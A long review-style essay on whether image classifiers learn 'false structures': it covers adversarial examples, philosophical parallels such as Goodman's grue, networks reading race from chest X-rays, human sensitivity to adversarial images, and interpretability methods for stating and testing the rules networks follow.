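Thesing and colleagues use the word "false" in two ways. Formally, they call a rule false only if it mislabels some picture. Elsewhere they contrast what networks learn with what people use to recognise a cat, such as whiskers, paws and pointed ears. A network might label every picture correctly using patterns that nobody has noticed. Its structure would then differ from ours without being false by the formal definition.

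They think the difference may also have advantages. The learned structures seem to need little data and computing power, so for some tasks the human brain may be "a complete overkill". They also ask whether such a structure might allow accurate predictions that the original structure does not. The definition rules this out because the original structure classifies every picture correctly. But it is possible if "original structure" means the way people do the task, since doctors misread some X-rays.

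Ilyas and colleagues argue that standard training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor a tail or a pair of ears over any other equally predictive pattern. They therefore call adversarial vulnerability a "human-centric phenomenon". They also warn that forcing a network's explanations to look sensible to people can hide the patterns the network uses.

This explains why training produces such networks, but their answers can still be wrong. People supply the labels, and a slightly altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so "frog" is the wrong answer even if the network reached it through a pattern that usually predicts frogs.

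### Emeralds and test pictures

The dispute resembles Goodman's riddle about why green emeralds support "all emeralds are green" but not "all emeralds are grue", where "grue" means green before a certain date and blue afterwards. The date in this definition doesn't make "grue" less basic than "green", because someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before the date and green afterwards) would define "green" as "grue before the date and bleen afterwards". Goodman concluded that the only advantage of "green" is that people already rely on it. The philosopher W. V. Quine added that evolution shaped which similarities people notice, because noticing useful ones helped their ancestors survive.

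In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner points out that Quine's defence is only practical. It gives people some reason to trust the patterns they notice, but no reason to think other patterns are useless. Quine himself expected mature sciences to stop relying on everyday similarity. Buckner speculates that this may already be happening in the study of proteins, where networks that predict folding may rely on complex patterns spread along the whole molecule.

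Testing a network on more pictures from the same pool is like looking at more emeralds before the date, so a good score does not show whether a pattern will continue to hold. The relabelling experiments have the same limitation, because they used only one collection of pictures to test the patterns that people overlook.

### Useful patterns that are not in the scene

Buckner adds a third category, artefacts, to the usual division of patterns into real signals and random noise. An artefact can predict something reliably without being a feature of the thing itself. For example, lens flare in a photograph reveals where the light came from, even though the bright spots were not in the scene.

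Another example comes from mathematics. A sum of smooth waves can approximate a sudden step, but it overshoots beside the jump by about 9% of the step's height. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump without lowering it. The overshoot marks the jump's position very well but is misleading about its height, and someone who knows how the overshoot arises can use it safely.

The compression traces that Ramos and colleagues found are artefacts of how people process photographs. Buckner is more concerned that networks might create artefacts of their own, as the sum of waves does. But he warns against dismissing every pattern that people cannot see. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that are invisible to us.

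Buckner proposes to identify which network designs produce which patterns, to check whether very different methods find the same pattern, and to test whether changing the pattern changes anything else. Agreement between methods can rule out a quirk of one network, but not an artefact of the camera, because every network learns from the same photographs.

The test by intervention works well for Buckner's own example. Flickering sunlight in a certain German forest used to give him a visual migraine, so the shimmering shape he saw predicted perfectly that he was in that forest. Medicine could remove the shape without changing the forest. The test can be too strict for labels, though. Whiskers are a good sign that an animal is a cat, even though it would still be a cat if they were cut off. Buckner accepts that some sciences may need a weaker requirement.

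### Reading race from X-rays

Medical images provide a striking example of a pattern that people apparently miss. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict the race that patients had reported for themselves, which the researchers treat as a social category and not a biological one. They used chest X-rays from three large collections, each with more than 50,000 patients. The table shows how well different kinds of information identified Black patients, as an AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

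| Information | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, tested on the same collection | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays, tested on another collection | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.94–0.96 |
| Chest X-rays, trained with diseases balanced between groups | 0.75 |
| Age, sex, disease and build, without the X-ray | 0.64–0.65 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |

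The pattern does not seem to be in any one place. In most cases, networks did almost as well with a ninth of the picture as with the whole. They also did well on pictures filtered to leave only fine detail, which radiologists could not recognise as X-rays. Most of these results fit the view that the pattern is a real regularity, since it holds when the hospital changes. The figure of 0.75 may mean that disease matters more than the diagnoses alone suggest, although a smaller training set could also have lowered it.

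It is less certain that people cannot see the pattern. Gichoya and colleagues describe a tacit belief among radiologists that recognising race is almost impossible, but they did not measure how well radiologists could guess. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) found some visible features that its classifier may use. The classifier gave a higher probability of Black race when bones stood out more clearly and a lower probability when the upper lungs were larger. Clipping the brightest areas may have left some bone visible, so the two studies need not conflict.

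Other researchers think the networks recognise race indirectly. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, studied ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks trained at one medical centre predicted race from the most common view with an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.60, while predicting it from a list of each patient's illnesses gave 0.62. When the researchers selected training patients so that race correlated with age or sex, the AUC for race rose to as much as 0.85, about the same as for age or sex itself. Networks can therefore use age or sex as a substitute for race, but this doesn't show that they did so in the chest X-rays, where the known substitutes predicted race far less accurately than the images did.

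Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Black and White*, in effect ran a conflict test on chest X-rays. They varied the test set from one in which all the White patients were men and all the others were women to one in which this was reversed. The AUC for race fell from about 0.93 to 0.87. If the network had used only sex, its AUC would have fallen from nearly 1 to nearly 0, since a similar network could recognise sex almost perfectly. Reversing age in the same way lowered the AUC to about 0.85. Bachina and colleagues conclude that such confounders may be the main explanation, but judging by their figures, age and sex each seem to contribute fairly little.

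Differences in how hospitals take and describe X-rays could still contribute to race prediction. *RadDiff* (2026) compared X-rays that a classifier had confidently labelled White or Asian and found that the reports described one group as normal more often. It attributed race prediction largely to non-biological factors. But a difference between two groups of X-rays does not prove that the network uses it.

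A network can also recognise race without using it to diagnose disease. Gichoya and colleagues doubted that technical fixes could remove racial information, because it survived so many alterations. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, had the narrower goal of reducing the use of race as a shortcut. They achieved this by cropping X-rays to a box around the lungs, which did not make diagnoses less accurate.

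### Can people guess a network's label?

If networks used patterns entirely foreign to human vision, people should have no idea how a network will label a strange picture. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this by asking people to guess the labels. Many of the pictures were the ones that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet. The researchers emphasised the share of participants who did better than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often people and networks agreed:

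| Pictures and choices | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Television static, eight pictures to match to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine labels | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
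| Photographs with a small visible patch of noise | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with a misleading surface pattern | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures give very different impressions. With 48 labels, a participant who agreed with the network on just two of 48 pictures counted as above chance, and Zhou and Firestone also counted half of those who agreed on one. If everyone had guessed at random, about 45% of participants would have counted as above chance. None of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels agreed with the network on half the pictures or more.

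Dujmović and colleagues also made the choices harder. For a glowing orange curve that AlexNet had labelled "volcano", they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives. On ten such pictures, people agreed with AlexNet 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, agreement was 49.8%. People apparently noticed a colour or curve and ruled out labels that didn't fit, while the network was more than 99% confident in one label out of 1,000. The 28.5% is not typical, because the researchers chose the alternatives to be confusing, but it shows how much agreement depends on the choices offered.

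Even weak agreement between people and classifiers is evidence that people can see some of the patterns. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the two may differ partly because they can give different kinds of answers. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one, but a classifier has to pick a label. Their results do not extend to faint perturbations, for which they doubt that anyone could guess the classifier's labels. The limits of the eye might explain why people would fail, since some perturbations are too weak to change any pixel on a screen.

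### Faint changes that influence people

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues later tested fainter perturbations in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). In their first experiment, 38 people briefly saw a picture and chose between its true class and the class that the perturbation favoured. They made mistakes about 4 to 9 percentage points more often than when the same perturbation was upside down. These perturbations were still fairly strong, changing each pixel value by up to 32 brightness steps, and may simply have hidden important parts of the object.

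The later experiments had no time limit and used changes of 2 to 16 steps. In the most convincing one, 389 people compared two copies of the same picture, such as an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some rounds they had to choose the more cat-like copy, and in others the more truck-like one. Their choices matched the perturbation about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The same pair led to different choices depending on the question, so people could not simply have been choosing the more distorted copy.

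The effect was much smaller on people than on networks. With changes of 2 steps, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time, and a network not used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time, where chance is 50%.

People responded more to perturbations made with vision transformers than to those made with convolutional networks. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and people slightly preferred pictures whose perturbations had stronger edges. Part of the effect may therefore come from faint changes to outlines, a cue people normally use. The experiments show that people are at least slightly sensitive to adversarial perturbations, which weakens Thesing and colleagues' suggestion that people may be unable to detect false structures. But they don't show that people and networks give these patterns similar importance.

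### When is a cue false?

Part of the disagreement comes from using different standards, since a cue can be false by one standard but not by another. A cue might count as false because people don't use it, because it stops working when conditions change, or because it neither affects the label nor is affected by it.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes networks that predict from a knee X-ray how much pain a patient feels, and that may help to explain racial differences in pain which had puzzled doctors. Suppose such a network responds to fine damage in the bone that causes pain but that doctors do not look for. The verdict then depends on both the standard and the scanner:

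| Standard for calling the cue false | New hospital, same type of scanner | New hospital, scanner that blurs the damage |
|---|---|---|
| People do not use it | false | false |
| It fails when conditions change | not false | false |
| It has no causal tie to the label | not false | not false |

Some structures are false by every standard. The COVID-19 networks that recognised the hospital learned one such structure, and *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes similar pneumonia networks. Doctors would not diagnose a patient from the hospital's style of X-ray, the cue fails when the mix of patients changes, and the style neither causes the disease nor results from it.

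Failure under changed conditions is the most useful standard for anyone deciding whether to use a classifier. It is also the closest to the formal definition, because both depend on which pictures the classifier will have to label. A causal tie can help predict which changes will break a cue, but as the blurred X-ray shows, it doesn't guarantee that the cue will keep working. If people don't use a cue, that is weak evidence that the cue is wrong, though it does make the network's answers harder for a doctor to check.

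Even a cue that works at every hospital can do harm if the labels are wrong. If doctors everywhere overlook a disease more often in one racial group, a network that recognises race can match their diagnoses better by also missing the disease more often in that group. Testing the network at a new hospital would not reveal the problem if the doctors there made the same mistake.

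## What would a full account of the learned structures require?

Thesing and colleagues call for a research programme on false structures but do not set out its parts. They could not give a full account of what the network learned even for their own stripe pictures, and they leave a rigorous statement of the network's rule and a full test of it for later. Problems in the experiments so far show most of what the programme needs, and the available tools come mainly from other researchers.

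A complete account looks achievable for the stripes. Every picture in the experiment is one of 60 stripes with the same small amount added to every pixel. For each stripe, one could raise this shift from −0.01 to 0.01 and note where the network's label changes from "horizontal" to "vertical". If the label changes only once for each stripe, the 60 thresholds fully describe the network's rule for pictures of this kind. Halving the range ten times would locate each threshold to within 0.00002, using about 600 pictures in all. Under the pixel-sum rule, all 60 thresholds would be 0. This account would not cover a stripe with faint noise added or a picture with two stripes.

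### A language for rules

The network's weights determine every label it gives, but nobody can look at millions of weights and predict how it will label a new picture. A useful account has to be short enough for people to work with, and the language it is written in limits what it can express.

A rule written in words is easy to understand but vague. "Blue line" does not specify how long or how blue the line must be, so to test the rule, a person or another program must decide which pictures contain one, and either can make mistakes. Arithmetic on pixels is exact, but "fire truck" is hard to define that way. Many researchers instead describe a network by its circuits, the parts that together produce a particular behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such work, mentions that researchers in the 1990s instead described sequence-reading networks as finite-state automata,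 which are simple machines that move between a fixed set of states as each new item arrives.

Researchers should choose the language for describing rules before they examine the network, because almost any rule looks short in a language made to fit it. They also need a looser definition of a false structure that allows for a few mistakes by the network on its training set.

### Measuring agreement

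Thesing and colleagues suggest using $P(C)$ to measure how far a false structure is from the truth. A test of a candidate rule also has to compare that rule with the network. Let $f(x)$ be the correct label, $h(x)$ the network's label and $g(x)$ the candidate's. Over a stated distribution of pictures, the rate of disagreement is

$$D = P\big(g(x) \neq h(x)\big).$$

This number alone is not very informative when the network is accurate. Suppose there are two labels, and a network mislabels 500 of 10,000 pictures. The candidate predicts 400 mistakes, and the network makes 300 of them:

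| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate predicts the correct label | 9,400 | 200 |
| Candidate predicts a mistake | 100 | 300 |

The candidate agrees with the network on 97% of the pictures. The original structure, which predicts no mistakes, agrees on 95%, so by this measure the candidate is only slightly better. But the candidate predicted 60% of the network's mistakes, and 75% of the mistakes it predicted occurred. These two percentages show how much the candidate adds, and a good account needs both to be high.

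A random sample can put a limit on $D$. If the candidate disagrees with the network on at least 1% of pictures, the chance of drawing 299 pictures without a single disagreement is at most

$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495.$$

Finding no disagreements in 299 pictures shows with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 pictures. These numbers apply only if the candidate is chosen before the pictures are sampled. Someone who tries 100 candidates on the same sample and keeps one that passes needs 757 pictures for the 1% limit, because trying more candidates makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck.

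The limit applies only to the distribution that supplied the pictures. Suppose a network labels 99.9% of ordinary pictures correctly, but a faint perturbation can reverse its label on every one of them. The original structure would pass the 299-picture test about 74% of the time, even though the network doesn't follow it. Random sampling almost never produces such perturbations and also misses rare pictures, such as a fire truck in a swimming pool.

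Testers therefore need separate samples of ordinary pictures, pictures with conflicting cues, and perturbed pictures. They should attack the candidate as well as the network. For example, if the stripe network follows the pixel-sum rule, the slight brightening that reverses the rule's label should also reverse the network's.

### Finding candidates automatically

Measuring agreement requires a candidate cue, and people may not think of the right one. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, used a language model to search for candidates. Their program, SAIA, proposes a cue, generates or edits pictures to test it, and revises its proposal when the results don't fit. It found that a version of CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, a network that locates objects, relies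 on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

To score a description, Li and colleagues generate ten pictures that should get high scores from the network and ten that should get low ones, then count how often the prediction is right. This measures agreement only roughly, since even 20 correct predictions out of 20 would leave a disagreement rate of up to 14% possible at 95% confidence. In SAIA's own checks, all the pictures are meant to contain the object, with or without the cue, so they do not test whether the cue is enough without the object, as when a blue line in a garden produces the label "fire truck".

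Other methods look for candidates inside the network. Sparse autoencoders break a layer's activity down into features. Sharma (2026) applied one to an aircraft classifier in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*. Several features matched recognisable parts of aircraft, but some had more than one meaning, and the method located them only roughly. *ConceptScope* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to find cues that correlate with a class in a data set. These cues can serve as candidates, but a network trained on the data may not use them.

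Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, went further by tracing how features in one layer affect features in later ones. They trained a second network to imitate some of the calculations in a vision transformer using a list of 6,144 features, and then read the connections between features from its weights. To check the result, they blocked the ten features with the strongest connections for each of 50 ImageNet classes, replacing their activity with its average. The table shows accuracy on those classes:

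| Network | Nothing blocked | Ten random features | Ten most connected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 66% | 22% |
| DINO (trained without labels) | 76% | 73% | 62% |
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet | 70% | 66% | 44% |

The connections clearly identify features that matter, especially in CLIP. Chen, Li and Peng then searched for spurious features automatically, by flagging features that strongly affect a class but are rarely active in pictures of that class. This method picked out graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", two cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had already found with human help.

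These two examples do not show how many cues the method misses or how many harmless features it flags. Its criterion would also fail on the fire trucks. The method classes features that are both influential and frequent as "causal", and the blue line is both if every picture of a truck has one. Chen, Li and Peng try to reduce this problem by combining pictures from three data sets, but this helps only if some of those pictures lack the cue.

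They also used the features to correct a classifier built on CLIP. Blocking features that were important on only one kind of background raised its accuracy on waterbirds over land from 48% to 71%, compared with 53% for a sparse autoencoder. Accuracy on landbirds over land fell from 98% to 95%. The correction required knowing in advance that the background was the problem.

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, looked for misleading cues without using labels for them. Their method recovered the known cues in coloured digits and in Waterbirds, but in celebrity photographs the directions it found only partly matched the gender labels. Suppressing those directions still raised worst-group accuracy by up to 10.4 percentage points. The cue a network uses may therefore not exactly match a category that people have labelled, which makes it harder to judge whether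 a method's answer is right.

### What a circuit leaves out

A circuit can be a more complete description than a list of cues, because it includes the calculations that combine them. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) search for a small set of connections in a vision transformer that is enough to recognise a class. They remove the object from a picture, fill the gap with plausible background, and run both versions through the network. They then replace the activity in connections outside the circuit with activity from the version without the object. If the network still recognises the class almost as accurately, the circuit counts as faithful. Their circuits used up to ten times fewer connections than those found by earlier methods.

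Faithfulness in this sense is weaker than agreement. Two classifiers that are both 90% accurate can give different labels on up to 20% of pictures if they make their mistakes on different ones. The method may also miss a cue in the background, because the background remains when the object is removed, and connections outside the circuit can still carry the cue. To find the circuit for a false cue, researchers would have to remove the cue instead of the object.

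The choice of example pictures also affects the circuit. To address this, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run a search many times on random subsets of the examples and keep only the parts that it selects almost every time. They prove how many pictures could be added, removed or replaced without affecting those selections. If each subset leaves out 90% of the pictures on average, and a part must appear in more than 95% of the circuits, the guarantee covers five such changes. On pictures unlike the original examples, the resulting circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones.

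A circuit meant to describe a false structure should reproduce the network's mistakes, so accuracy is the wrong goal for it. In one example, the method kept neurons that respond to a crocodile's teeth and dropped one that responds to a bird. Anani and colleagues present this as removing a spurious cue, but if the network does use the bird to recognise crocodiles, an account of its rule has to include the bird.

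### The shape of the boundary

A classifier's decision boundary, the surface where one label changes to another, also determines its labels. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured this surface around 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. For each picture, they searched for the shortest change that would alter the label, then for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also sampled random mixtures of these directions.

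The decision boundary stayed close in all the directions, and its distance grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. This counts against the idea that adversarial perturbations reach isolated points or thin spikes where the network fails. With standard training, the perturbations were still hard to see at the 50th direction. After adversarial training, they became visible at about the 20th, and the boundary was farther away and flatter. The training method affected the boundary much more than the network's design or accuracy did.

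These measurements can rule out some rules, but they can't identify the one the network follows. The pixel-sum rule has a flat boundary, and only one direction leads straight to it, because changes at right angles to that direction leave the sum unchanged. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so if a flat boundary separated a picture's class from each of the other nine, an exact search of this kind would find at most nine directions. The search found 50, so no set of nine such sums can describe the networks near these pictures. A candidate rule for a CIFAR-10 network should be tested in the same way, and its boundary should also be close to the pictures in about 50 directions.

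### Benchmarks with a known answer

Nobody knows the full rule that a network trained on ordinary photographs follows, so researchers need networks whose dependences are known to check whether a method finds the right answer. Li and colleagues built 130 such classifiers, with 18 types of dependence. Each combines a program that detects an object with one that detects a cue, such as a beach behind a bird, and lowers the score when the cue is missing.

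Ten further classifiers depended on two cues each. SAIA found both cues in four of the five classifiers that needed them together, but in only one of the five for which either cue was enough. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops searching once it has found one cue. It is also generally harder to detect two cues when either is enough, because removing one changes little as long as the other remains. Detect, Chen and colleagues' tool that changes one attribute of a generated picture at a time, may have the same problem.

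The low score matters because networks seem to learn such either-or rules in practice, as the tags on horse pictures and the coloured squares on dog pictures suggested. SAIA used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, so a newer model might do better.

When researchers build a cue into a network, they know the rule exactly, but a network that learns from data may combine cues in messier ways. Planting a cue in the training data is more realistic, but the experimenters must confirm that the network uses it, as Adebayo and colleagues did. A good benchmark would include both types of network. It would also include networks that ignore the cue, to catch false alarms.

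A full account should also include cues that people cannot see. None of SAIA's 18 types is such a cue, and a method that describes cues in words and tests them with generated pictures would struggle to find a brightness difference of 0.01. Yet Thesing and colleagues care most about unstable structures, and they treat work on which parts of the data decide a label as a rather different programme. Their stripe network would make a good first test case, since measuring its 60 thresholds would give known answers to check a method's results against.

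### Predicting the rule before training

A full account would need a theory that states the conditions under which a network learns a given false structure, because even a perfect description of one network would not explain why training produced it. Researchers could then use the theory to predict the result from the data and the training settings. Existing theorems about instability mostly concern networks that fit the data, or data without a competing false cue.

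LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, come closer. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The correct label is $+1$ if the first two numbers differ and $-1$ if they match. The third number is a shortcut that equals the label except in a share $\lambda$ of the examples. They train a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, using a fresh batch of examples for each update.

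They prove that if $\lambda$ is small enough and $d$ is large enough, the trained network follows the shortcut almost completely. It is right on nearly all inputs where the shortcut is right and wrong on nearly all the others. This happens even with roughly as many examples as the network would need to learn the correct rule without the shortcut. At the start of training, the push towards the shortcut is about $\sqrt d$ times stronger than the push towards the correct rule. Once the network fits most examples using the shortcut, those examples contribute little further training signal, as in gradient starvation.

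"Small enough" here means that $\lambda$ must shrink faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows, so the theorem gives no definite percentage. In simulations with 100 numbers and more frequent exceptions, some units began to learn the correct rule after about 500 adjustments. The network eventually classified both groups correctly, although other units still responded to the shortcut. A simplified model of a single unit suggests how the timing depends on the exceptions. While the correct feature is still weak, it grows at the rate

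$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

This gives 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions, 0.09 when 1% are, and 0.014 when 0.1% are. In this model, rarer exceptions delay the correct rule but do not prevent it, so a network's final rule may depend on when training stops. LaBonte and Muthukumar have not proved this for a whole network.

Their theorem supports the idea that training tends to produce the simpler rule, but it does little to explain instability. The shortcut is as large as every other number in the input, so reversing it is not a faint change. A theory of unstable false structures would also have to vary the size of the cue and predict which cue the classifier will rely on when there are many.

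### Is there a rule short enough to state?

The programme assumes that a network's behaviour has a description much shorter than its weights. That was true for the pairs of numbers, where a network with 104 hidden units learned something close to "label 1 if $x_2$ is not 0", but the experimenters had planted that rule. A network trained on photographs might instead add up thousands of weak cues, each with exceptions, and have quirks that depend on its random starting point. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, finds the strongest evidence for this kind of reverse engineering in language model behaviours such as continuing a repeated pattern, which are much narrower than recognising any of 1,000 kinds of object.

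Researchers can test whether a short rule describes a network's mistakes by recording how many of them a description predicts as it gets longer. If one sentence predicts 60% of the mistakes and a page predicts 90%, the network has a rule worth stating, even if the last 10% never fit. If a page predicts only 5%, and each added line helps only with the pictures that suggested it, there is probably no short rule in that language, though there might be one in another. Comparing networks trained from different random starting points would also help, because a short rule may describe what they share even if no short rule fully describes any one of them.

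To establish Thesing and colleagues' conjecture, researchers would have to fix the rule in advance, show that it predicts the network's labels on new pictures of each kind, including perturbed ones, and then show that it is unstable and simpler than the original structure. Good descriptions could also count against the conjecture. If the rules relied on large, visible cues such as feeders and snow, they might predict a network's ordinary mistakes very well but not its errors under faint perturbations. False structures would then be real and common, but the instability would need another explanation.
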